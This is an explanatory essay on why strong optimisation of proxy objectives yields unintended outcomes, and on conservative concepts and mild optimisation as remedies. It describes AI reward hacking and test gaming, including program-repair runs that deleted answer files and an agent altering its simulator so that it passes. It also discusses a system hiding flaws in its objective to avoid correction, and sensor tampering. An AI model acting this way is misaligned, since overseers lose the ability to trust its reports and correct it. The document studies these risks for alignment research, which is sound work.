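# Why strong optimisation produces outcomes nobody intended, and how cautious concepts and limited search try to prevent them

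## What it means to optimise a specified goal

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores best on some measure. An engineer who simulates a thousand wing shapes and keeps the one with the least drag is optimising, and so is a chess program that compares moves. In much of artificial intelligence, people give a system a function that assigns a number to each possible result, and the system looks for a result with a high number. This causes problems when the function captures only part of what those people want. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical team that asks a machine-learning system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might be glad of a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies. A plan to multiply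 robotic laboratories could produce results quickly but do unacceptable harm to the biosphere. Unless the function takes account of the biosphere, nothing in it favours the acceptable plan.

An *objective* is the function a system uses to score outcomes, whether people wrote it or the system acquired it in training. A *proxy* is an objective that stands in for what its author wants but only partly matches it. A search's *space of options* is the set of options it could choose from, and the *argmax* is the option in that set with the highest score. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search selects, for example how many options it compares before taking the best.

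Suppose programmers train a system to play a video game and reward it for its score, as a proxy for playing well. A weak learner can raise the score only by playing better, but a stronger one may find a glitch that yields an enormous score. It will then exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers care about. Taylor and colleagues conclude that improving a system can make it less likely to win in the sense its makers intended. The objective stays the same, but the stronger system has more options within reach, and the argmax depends on the set of options as much as on the function.

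### Measuring how hard a search selects

The bit, the unit of information theory, is a natural measure of optimisation pressure. *Optimization*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, defines the measure using the probability p that a random try would do at least as well as the search did. The search exerted log2(1/p) bits of optimisation. If only one random try in a million would do as well, that is about 19.9 bits.

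The simplest kind of search draws N options at random and keeps the best. On average, the winner ranks at about the top 1/N of everything the search might have drawn, so p is about 1/N and the pressure is about log2 N bits. Picking the best of two options gives about one bit, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 10. Each further bit doubles the number of draws needed, so random sampling soon becomes impractical. Reaching 100 bits would take about 10^30 draws. Planning, calculation and learning matter because they can reach results that are out of reach for random sampling.

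The number of bits depends on the random baseline chosen. A manufactured object is extremely improbable compared with random arrangements of matter, but quite ordinary compared with other manufactured objects. *Optimization* also acknowledges that the mathematics often can't be applied directly to real cases. The bits measure success only on the objective being optimised. Ten bits of selection on a proxy put the result in the top thousandth of the proxy's ranking, but not necessarily near the top of its author's own ranking.

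The same entry compares two ways of predicting a physical process. The best way to predict where a ball will roll down a complicated mountain is to follow the slope from point to point until the ball gets stuck in a pit. Hardly anyone can predict the next move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but almost anyone can predict who will win. Similarly, a person who gives a goal to a strong optimiser can be confident that the outcome will score highly but have very little idea what it will look like. This is harmless in chess, where only winning matters, but when the goal is a proxy for what the person wants, the unforeseen details may include everything the proxy left out.

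### What examples leave open

For many goals, nobody can write down the objective. No one has a formula for a smile or a well-made screwdriver, so engineers show a learning system examples labelled positive or negative and let it find a rule that separates them. This rule is the system's *concept*.

Any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. In a world of only ten objects, a concept either includes or excludes each object, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible concepts. Labelling four of the objects leaves 64 concepts that fit all four labels. Each unlabelled object is included by 32 of these concepts and excluded by the other 32.

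Real learning problems allow a vast number of possible concepts. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky counts them for small black-and-white pictures, 256 pixels on a side. Each picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. A learner with no preference among concepts would need to see every picture labelled before settling on one. Practical learners manage with a few thousand examples because they favour some concepts, usually simpler ones, over others that fit the examples equally well. This built-in preference, called *inductive bias*, determines how the learner treats everything the examples did not cover, and the person who supplied the examples may not share it.

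Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about the US Army, which he had heard in several versions but could never trace to a source. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. They had held back another 100 photographs as a test, and the network sorted all of them correctly. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Even if the story is false, its statistical point is sound. The test could not reveal the mistake because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs. Success on examples is a reliable sign of success on new cases only if the new cases come from the same source.

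### The smiling-faces exchange

A dispute between two people turned these points into an argument about advanced AI. It began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines far more intelligent than people to treat people well. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines values instead. Relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and human unhappiness discouraged it.

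Later retellings often shorten this to training an AI on smiling faces and leave out a caution Hibbard attached. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because the average would rise if unhappy people died, an outcome nobody would want.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) quoted the proposal as an example of technical failure. If a machine with this kind of recogniser at its core grew powerful enough, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" A molecular smiley might fit the learned concept of a smile, and the same amount of matter makes far more molecular smileys than human beings.

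Hibbard objected as soon as he saw the draft. In an email of 5 June 2006, he argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any living person, and that it "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys (Hibbard 2006). He added that he had moved on from the hard-wired recogniser, which he had replaced in a 2004 paper with one that kept learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard 2006), his summary of the exchange, he wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

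Yudkowsky (2006), replying on 6 June, objected to the idea behind the word "fooled". He argued that the machine is its code, so it does not stand apart from that code and reject it if it seems mistaken. He also argued that a weak machine cannot make molecular smileys, so none appear in training and nobody corrects it about them. Once it can make them, a trainer's frown counts for little against the enormous number of smileys.

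On 7 June 2006, Hibbard emailed Yudkowsky to ask whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant friendliness, and distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as somebody wishes. Telling a molecular smiley from a human smile is trivial, since the two differ in countless ways, but nothing about the smiley itself determines whether it should be classed as a positive. *Magical Categories* later gave a version of this argument in which the training set has three smiles as positives and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negatives. After training, the machine meets galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. The training set does not settle whether molecular smileys are smiles, because a concept that includes them and one that excludes them both fit it without error. Even the human concept of a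 smile changes with its purpose, and a person sorting artworks would probably say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

In his last and best answer, an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard accepted that classification was the issue and appealed to human consensus. He argued that people agree on the meanings of words well enough to understand one another, and that practically everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine whose learning is reinforced by agreement with people would therefore learn to classify as people do, at least wherever they agree.

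Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the charge of contradiction, because Hibbard's own summary describes reinforcement learning, the framework he favoured, as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, a machine can correctly predict that people would refuse to call a molecular smiley a smile, and still score it as one. The appeal to consensus is harder to dismiss. A better learner gets better at matching human verdicts, so intelligence becomes useful to the motive as well as to the means. But this leaves two gaps. First, people have reached no consensus on cases they have never met. Yudkowsky observes that pictures of the living and the dead from ancient Greece contain nothing that would settle whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder. Second, the machine also has to recognise agreement, and it could make the same kind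 of mistake there, producing molecular loudspeakers that chirp approval instead of molecular smileys.

### Two separate faults

*Magical Categories* ends with a case that got little attention in the email exchange. Suppose Hibbard succeeds completely, so that the machine's concept covers every human expression he would call a smile and nothing else. A weak machine would still produce smiles by pleasing people, but Yudkowsky argues that a very powerful one would take a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies.

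Optimisation can go wrong because the concept includes the wrong things, as with the molecular smiley. Even when the concept's boundary is right, the search can still pick out the most extreme things inside it, as with the wired face. Yudkowsky calls a maximum at such a strange extreme *edge instantiation*.

An overly simple concept and strong search make each other worse. A concept that wrongly includes molecular smileys does little damage in a system that picks among ordinary ways of cheering people up, because the system will rarely come across one. A strong search will find the smileys and favour them because they score highest. If the objective counts smiling faces and ignores their size, shrinking each face to a tenth of its width allows about a thousand times as many from the same material, and shrinking them further raises the score again. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on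 Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, describes Hibbard's proposal as a simple concept under heavy optimisation pressure.

The wired face is also a concept error, because Hibbard wanted happiness and a smile was only a sign of it. An objective that captured everything he cared about would have no terrible maximum, so hard search is dangerous only while the objective is incomplete. But nobody in the dispute claimed to have a complete objective, and without one, bad concepts and hard search need different repairs. A better concept of "smile" would not prevent the wired face, and a gentler search would make the molecular smiley less likely without correcting the concept.

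### From a dispute to a research agenda

The vocabulary took about a decade to settle. Yudkowsky published *Magical Categories* in August 2008 and an essay on measuring optimisation power that October. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the problem to a much wider readership. It used the name *perverse instantiation*, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Yudkowsky's Arbital pages, from about 2015 and 2016, divided the problem into narrower topics, with separate pages on edge instantiation and conservative concepts.

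Taylor and colleagues applied these ideas to machine learning in 2016. Their agenda lists eight research topics, some meant to help people specify what they want and others to limit the damage when the specification is wrong. The list includes conservative concepts and mild optimisation, which they present as unsolved problems. They note that many systems of the time were mild optimisers only because they lacked the resources to be anything else. That safeguard does not last as systems improve.

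This work has produced four responses. The first is to draw the concept narrowly around the known examples, so that it admits few things unlike them. The second is to keep every concept that fits the examples and have the system ask a person about cases that those concepts classify differently. The third, mild optimisation, leaves the concept as it is and limits the search, so that the system pursues its goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. The fourth rejects the set-up that the other three try to make safe. In his November 2022 essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner argues that a well-built agent would not search for the plan that some fixed score rates highest.

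## The case that the highest-scoring outcome is usually a strange one

The argument that strong search usually leads to edge instantiation begins with a general remark about optimisation by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), he considered a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell was responding to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk that treated fears of a machine takeover as part of a mythology surrounding computers.

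### Why a neglected variable goes to an extreme

A variable that the objective leaves out has no direct effect on the score, but a search may still push it to an extreme, usually because the variable uses up something the objective could use instead. Suppose a system scores outcomes by the number of smiling faces and has 1,000 kg of material. At half a kilogram each, it can make 2,000 faces. At one milligram each, it can make a billion. The objective doesn't include size, but smaller faces use less material, so any intermediate size scores lower than a slightly smaller one. The shrinking stops only at some other limit, such as the smallest arrangement of matter that still counts as a face.

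Colour is different, because red and blue faces score the same if they take equal resources to make. If blue pigment takes slightly more, the highest-scoring outcome contains no blue faces. The argument therefore applies only when the neglected variable competes with the objective for something scarce, such as material, energy, time or attention. Weak competition is enough, because the argmax includes every available saving, even one of 0.1 per cent that a careless search might miss. Competition is also common when the objective always rewards more of something. For example, an objective that rewarded only people's physical safety would push their freedom towards zero, since almost every free choice carries some risk.

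The claim that the highest-scoring outcome is usually strange is stronger than the claim that instructions are ambiguous. Suppose the system chose the mass of a face at random, with every mass between one milligram and half a kilogram equally likely. It would choose a face lighter than a gram about once in 500 tries. A system that maximises the number of faces chooses the lightest one every time. People form their idea of a face from ordinary examples, which lie well inside the range of possible masses, so the highest-scoring outcome looks strange to them.

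Russell imagines a search that can set every variable freely, whereas an agent in the world can reach only the states its actions lead to. An agent may also have reason to avoid extreme states it can't undo, in case it needs other options later. These constraints limit how far a weak agent will go. But they don't protect the neglected variable itself, because the agent keeps options open only to the extent that doing so helps its score. A more capable agent can also reach more states.

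### Maxima that nobody foresaw

A designer usually has a good outcome in mind, writes a scoring function and checks that this outcome scores well. But another outcome may score higher. An *unforeseen maximum* is a higher-scoring outcome that the designer did not think of, and edge instantiation is the case where this outcome lies at an extreme. To rule out unforeseen maxima, the designer would have to know which of all the options the system can consider scores highest. Inspecting the options people can imagine is a poor substitute for this when the system searches more widely than people do.

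Designers often want a system to find something unforeseen. Taylor and colleagues call the ability to solve problems in surprising ways "a feature, not a bug", since the appeal of learning systems is that they can find methods their programmers would have missed. The same ability lets them find loopholes such as the video-game glitch.

Engineers met this problem long before current AI. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose programs copy candidate designs with random changes and keep those that score best on a *fitness function*. In one project, this process produced an optical system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

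In another project, William Punch searched with physicists for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm minimised the energy that the model predicted. The winning design put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model to forbid this, but the next winner broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

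Strong search can reach strange results by exploiting mistakes in a model as well as omissions from a goal. The shrinking faces came from an omission, but in the carbon case the physicists' model gave wrong answers for arrangements unlike those they had tested, and the search favoured the arrangements where the errors lowered the predicted energy. Noise in a score has a related effect, because selecting the best score partly selects for lucky errors. However, the collection is weak evidence of how often strange results occur, because Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, and researchers who answer a call for surprising results rarely send in runs that went as planned.

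Unforeseen maxima also limit what a record of good behaviour can show. Suppose a system that maximises smiles can either tell jokes, which produce ten smiles an hour, or play music, which produces eight. It tells jokes, and everyone is satisfied. Then it gains a way to make a billion tiny smiling faces in an hour. With the same objective, it switches to making the faces, and its years of joke-telling gave no warning that it would. Yudkowsky calls this a *context change*. Testing helps only to the extent that the system's options during the tests match those it will have later.

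Taylor and colleagues add that a system able to model its programmers has an incentive to hide a fault in its objective if they would fix the fault on discovering it. The repaired system would pursue something else, which would not serve the current objective. The researchers therefore consider any safeguard unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the system failing to discover a fact or think of a strategy.

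### The cauldron and its patches

Yudkowsky's cauldron example, based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, tests whether designers can repair an objective when they see where its maximum lies. A person asks an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water and stop, but the agent floods the workshop. The simplest explanation is that its score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score better than four.

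The first patch limits the total mass the agent may move, say to 50 kg. Four ten-litre buckets of water weigh about 40 kg, so the intended plan is still allowed. The agent instead uses its 50 kg to build small machines, which build more machines, and together they flood the workshop. The rule allows this because it limits only the mass the agent moves itself, not what its machines move.

This illustrates the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Plans close to a forbidden plan often score highly for the same reason it did, so when a rule removes that plan, the new maximum is likely to lie just outside the rule. Here, more water still scores better, so the new winner also delivers a great deal of water. A rule against large effects would be broader, but nobody has found a formula for "large effect" that matches what people mean by it. Such a rule would also miss strange outcomes whose effects are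 small.

The second patch removes the reward for excess water by setting the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. But the agent is uncertain about the future and maximises its expected score, which is now the probability that the cauldron is full. Adding four buckets might make that probability 99.9 per cent. Building extra machines that keep refilling the cauldron, in case something removes the water, might raise it to 99.99 per cent. The agent prefers the second plan because its expected score is higher. The score can't exceed 1, but the agent can always put more effort into bringing its expected score closer to 1.

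The third patch changes the agent instead of the score. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected score of at least 0.999. It has no reason to prefer 0.9999 to 0.999. However, flooding the workshop also meets the threshold, and so does building another agent that maximises the score. The outcome depends on which acceptable plan the satisficer considers first. If an internal procedure ranks plans by some other measure, such as how little disk space they need, an extreme plan might come first.

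The first three versions of the agent prefer an extreme plan, whereas the satisficer is indifferent between a modest plan and an extreme one. If it considers ordinary plans first, it will probably fetch four buckets and stop. The example shows only that a threshold does not guarantee safety, not that the satisficer will flood the workshop.

Real attempts at patching have sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some of the new creatures had heavy heads on long, thin poles. They fell head first and swung their feet into the air, scoring almost ten times better without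 jumping. The second measure stopped rewarding motionless towers but still rewarded tall bodies.

In other cases, the patches worked. GenProg, a program that uses evolutionary search to repair faulty software, once changed a sorting program so that it always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. Other runs deleted the files containing the correct answers. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers eventually prevented all such failures by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, and got properly repaired programs. This was possible because each failure was harmless and visible, and the researchers could run the search again. The case against patching is therefore strongest where the first serious failure can't be undone, or where the system's options keep growing after the last patch.

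### A proof for a world of scarce resources

These examples don't establish when a neglected variable must cause harm, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about this for a simple model. In the model, a state of the world consists of L attributes, and the designer wants more of every one. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising, and each has a lowest possible value, its floor. The designer gives a robot a proxy that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

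Their first theorem is a precise version of Russell's remark. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

An attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of all four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no value can fall below zero, and the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being.

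| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps the designer, because revenue and engagement start too low. Past the balanced state, the designer loses more than they gain from each further increase in the proxy. The final state is only about 12 per cent worse than the start, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

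Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no such limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for each level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Three conditions are together sufficient. First, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, each attribute's marginal benefit, relative to its marginal cost in resources, never rises as the attribute grows and shrinks towards zero. Third, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive amount.

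The guarantee can fail when trade-offs stay fair indefinitely. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and resources limit that sum to 10. A robot that knows only about the first attribute can keep raising it while lowering the second by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. The harm in the general result therefore comes from trade-offs that get worse and worse, as well as from the robot's incomplete objective.

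The model also assumes that the proxy ignores some attributes entirely, which can be much more harmful than giving them the wrong weight. In the recommender example, a proxy that gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight would lead to a true utility of about 19 out of a possible 20. An objective learned from human judgements may give at least some weight to most things people care about, so the theorem applies most directly to objectives based on only a few measurable quantities.

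Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that it can raise the proxy only in ways that raise true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard, because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. The second is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot would destroy a great deal of something omitted for a tiny gain in the proxy, revision gives no useful guarantee, and the designer's only safe course is to switch the robot off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, the designer can keep choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and each short period of optimisation will help. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and does not interfere with them. In their model, combining the two remedies reaches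 the best feasible state.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could try to avoid the problem by describing their preferences in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much detail would be enough. In their model, a *true reward* function scores outcomes as the designer would, and the designer gives the agent a proxy for it. Both functions are *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

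Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of a plan made with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of skilfully optimising an arbitrary reward function. This can be far lower, because a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They place a safety threshold between the two baselines and call anything below it catastrophic, so catastrophe by this definition comes from competently pursuing the wrong objective.

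Their first theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × D(T ‖ b)

The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, which measures how many bits about the designer's preferences the proxy contains. A fixed-length message supplying those bits must be at least this long. The symbol a stands for attainability, the highest probability, across all outcomes, that a capable agent would produce a given outcome if it tried. Each outcome's probability is averaged over the environments the agent might face. T is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward from optimising the best reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes or the environment, plus half a standard deviation. D is the *KL divergence*, which measures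 how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability T to one that does so with probability b, so D(T ‖ b) = T log2(T/b) + (1 − T) log2((1 − T)/(1 − b)).

A simplified case in their paper illustrates the formula. Each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into 1/a groups, and the agent can reach only one group, which the designer can't identify in advance. The agent will take the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in many groups, because any of them could turn out to be the reachable one.

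Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, there are a million groups, and the threshold is 0.5. An uninformed proxy would rank a safe outcome first in about one group in 1,000. Raising that chance to one half takes at least about four bits of information per group. Because the groups are independent, the bits add up to about four million, or half a megabyte.

Half a megabyte of information is easy to supply, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how much a real task requires. Marklund and colleagues discuss an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks, but Marklund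 and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list. An outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying just one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate is much less secure than the theorem. If a share s of outcomes is safe, identifying a safe one takes about log2(1/s) bits, or about ten bits when one in 1,000 is safe. The estimate reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They may well be that rare among all conceivable records, most of which are noise. But the theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it, which makes safe outcomes equally rare among the attainable ones. Records that an agent could produce obey physical laws and begin from the present world, so a much larger share of them may be safe.

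### Does generalisation remove the difficulty?

The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution. Knowing that one blackout is bad would then not help us judge an almost identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in their second theorem, which divides the outcomes into clusters and assumes that reward is constant within a cluster but independent between clusters. The same bound holds, except that *a* now measures how likely a capable agent is to reach at least one outcome in a given cluster.

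A cluster is often easier to reach than any particular outcome in it, which makes the bound smaller. To argue that the bound stays large in the software example, Marklund and colleagues consider a deterministic environment and assume that either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is. Reaching a cluster is then no easier than reaching a single outcome in it.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the chance of reaching the cluster is still one in 1,000, and the factor 1/a is 1,000. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one about 63 per cent of the time, and the factor falls to about 1.6. Real clusters probably lie between these cases. For example, "the grid runs safely all year" covers an enormous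 number of possible records, and a capable agent could probably produce one of them, though it could hardly produce any particular one on demand.

Independence between clusters is also unrealistic, because someone who dislikes blackouts in one city will usually dislike them in another. A proxy can't contain more information about the designer's preferences than the preferences themselves do. If everything the designer cares about could be written down in a gigabyte, no proxy would need more than a gigabyte of information about it. The theorem treats rewards as independent across an unlimited number of outcomes, which in effect assumes that human preferences are unlimited in complexity.

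Patterns in human preferences help only if the learned proxy follows the same patterns, which a finite set of examples can't guarantee. The theorems are a strong reason for caution about objectives whose errors are spread unpredictably across outcomes, but they don't show that every learned objective has errors of this kind. They also apply only when the designer must fix the proxy in advance. A designer who can add information after learning which outcomes are attainable no longer has to plan for the rest, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn human preferences as one way to reduce the risk.

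They also suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, based on a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent starts from the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence between its new behaviour and the starting mixture of policies. λ sets the optimisation pressure: at zero, the agent keeps the starting behaviour, and as λ grows, it moves towards the policy that the proxy ranks highest. Their third theorem is that, however few bits the proxy may contain, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than the starting policies, provided only that those policies sometimes differ in true value.

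The proof uses a proxy made from a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. Near λ = 0, a slight increase in pressure shifts probability towards better policies more than towards worse ones, because the noise favours neither. The improvement may be very small, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ for an existing proxy. A real proxy can also have consistent faults. If it always rewards hiding a power cut, for example, even slight pressure may make the agent's behaviour worse.

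## The case for drawing concepts narrowly around known examples

If designers can't foresee which outcome a strong search will produce, they can try to shrink the set of outcomes that count as success. Yudkowsky proposes on Arbital that a learning system should look for a *conservative concept*, a rule that fits the examples, is reasonably simple, and counts as few other things as possible as positive. Ordinary learners mostly favour simplicity. The added requirement to count few other things as positive is meant to exclude the molecular smiley before a search can find it.

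Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a learner trying to guess a numerical concept. The learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but this also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the four known examples except being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and much more conservative. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated but even narrower, because it excludes 9 and 15. The narrowest rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", is conservative but not simple, and it is useless for finding a fifth example.

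The choice of concept matters most when an agent searches for the highest-scoring option that fits it. Suppose the agent must produce a number, and larger numbers score higher. If its concept is "all odd numbers", it will keep going past 9^999. If its concept is "primes between 3 and 19", the best it can do is 19, which is one of the known examples.

A conservative concept of a smiling face might include only the faces of actual humans who are smiling and experiencing pleasure. Yudkowsky claims that this would come much closer to the intended goal than molecular smileys and might serve as one safeguard among several, but he doesn't present it as a solution to alignment.

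### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and the burrito must be safe to eat. The designers show the AI five burritos and five other objects, none of them poisoned. A learner that picks the simplest rule that fits would leave out "and not poisonous", because the rule already separates the ten objects without it.

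The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as a negative example. The learner might then avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they add a ricin burrito too, the learner might still accept one laced with radioactive iodine-131. Each negative example may exclude only the hazard it contains, and someone has to think of that hazard first.

Positive examples can rule out dangers the designers never listed. None of the five burritos contained botulinum, ricin, iodine-131 or whatever poison the designers forgot, so a rule that stays close to the five in every respect excludes all of these. The designers need to find some burritos in which nothing went wrong, instead of listing everything that could. The rule must still be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of the others.

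Drawing the concept narrowly works only if the learner's description of a burrito includes the property that matters. If it records weight, shape and colour but no chemistry, a poisoned burrito can closely match the examples. Narrowness also can't remove a fault that all the examples share. If all five burritos came from a kitchen with lead in its water, the learner will treat lead as normal.

### Images and the things that cause them

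A poisonous burrito and a safe one can produce identical photographs. Yudkowsky therefore wants the concept's boundary drawn around the objects in the AI's world model that cause its sensory data, not around the images. A narrow concept of burrito images would accept a good photograph of a burrito, because it would closely match the training data.

Taylor and colleagues work through a similar problem in more detail. A system has to put food in a room, and its evidence comes from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. In state A, the system has put a sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, placed a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricked the person into pressing the button. The camera, scale and button give the same readings in both states.

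Their suggestion is to have a person place a real sandwich in the room while the system watches. The system records the resulting state of its world-model as G, and then scores any later state S by how closely it resembles G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The function φ reduces a detailed state to a short list of features, so the score is highest when the features of S match those of G. The difficulty is choosing the features. Taylor and colleagues propose features that help predict what the system would observe after various actions. Such features would probably distinguish A from B, because moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich in B is made of paper.

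Taylor and colleagues then describe a state C, in which the system has disconnected its sensors and plugged itself into a virtual world of its own making. Whatever it does there, it sees a sandwich, so its future observations are the same in C as in A. One possible fix is to require features that change slowly. Just before entering the virtual world, the system could still have looked at the table and found it empty, so the features at that moment differ from those of A. If features can't change suddenly, those of C must be close to those of the earlier moment, and so must also differ from those of A. Taylor and colleagues say this needs formal study. A conservative concept of real burritos therefore depends on a second unsolved problem, which is how to give a system goals about the world instead of its sensors.

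### The size principle

"As few things as possible" and "reasonably simple" are loose instructions, and a learner needs a way to trade one against the other. Work on human learning offers a formula. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum asked how people learn a concept from a few positive examples, which most learning programs of the 1990s could not do. He proposed that people treat the examples as a random sample from the concept.

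If a concept has s members, the probability of picking any particular one at random is 1/s. The probability of a particular series of n picks, its *likelihood*, is (1/s)^n. Examples drawn from a small concept therefore have a higher likelihood under that concept than under a larger one, and the ratio between the two likelihoods grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum named this the *size principle*.

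The table applies it to Yudkowsky's four positives, using only the numbers from 1 to 30.

| Concept | Members | Likelihood of the four positives | Relative to "odd numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 15 | 1/50,625 | 1 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1/6,561 | 7.7 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1/2,401 | 21 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1/256 | 198 |

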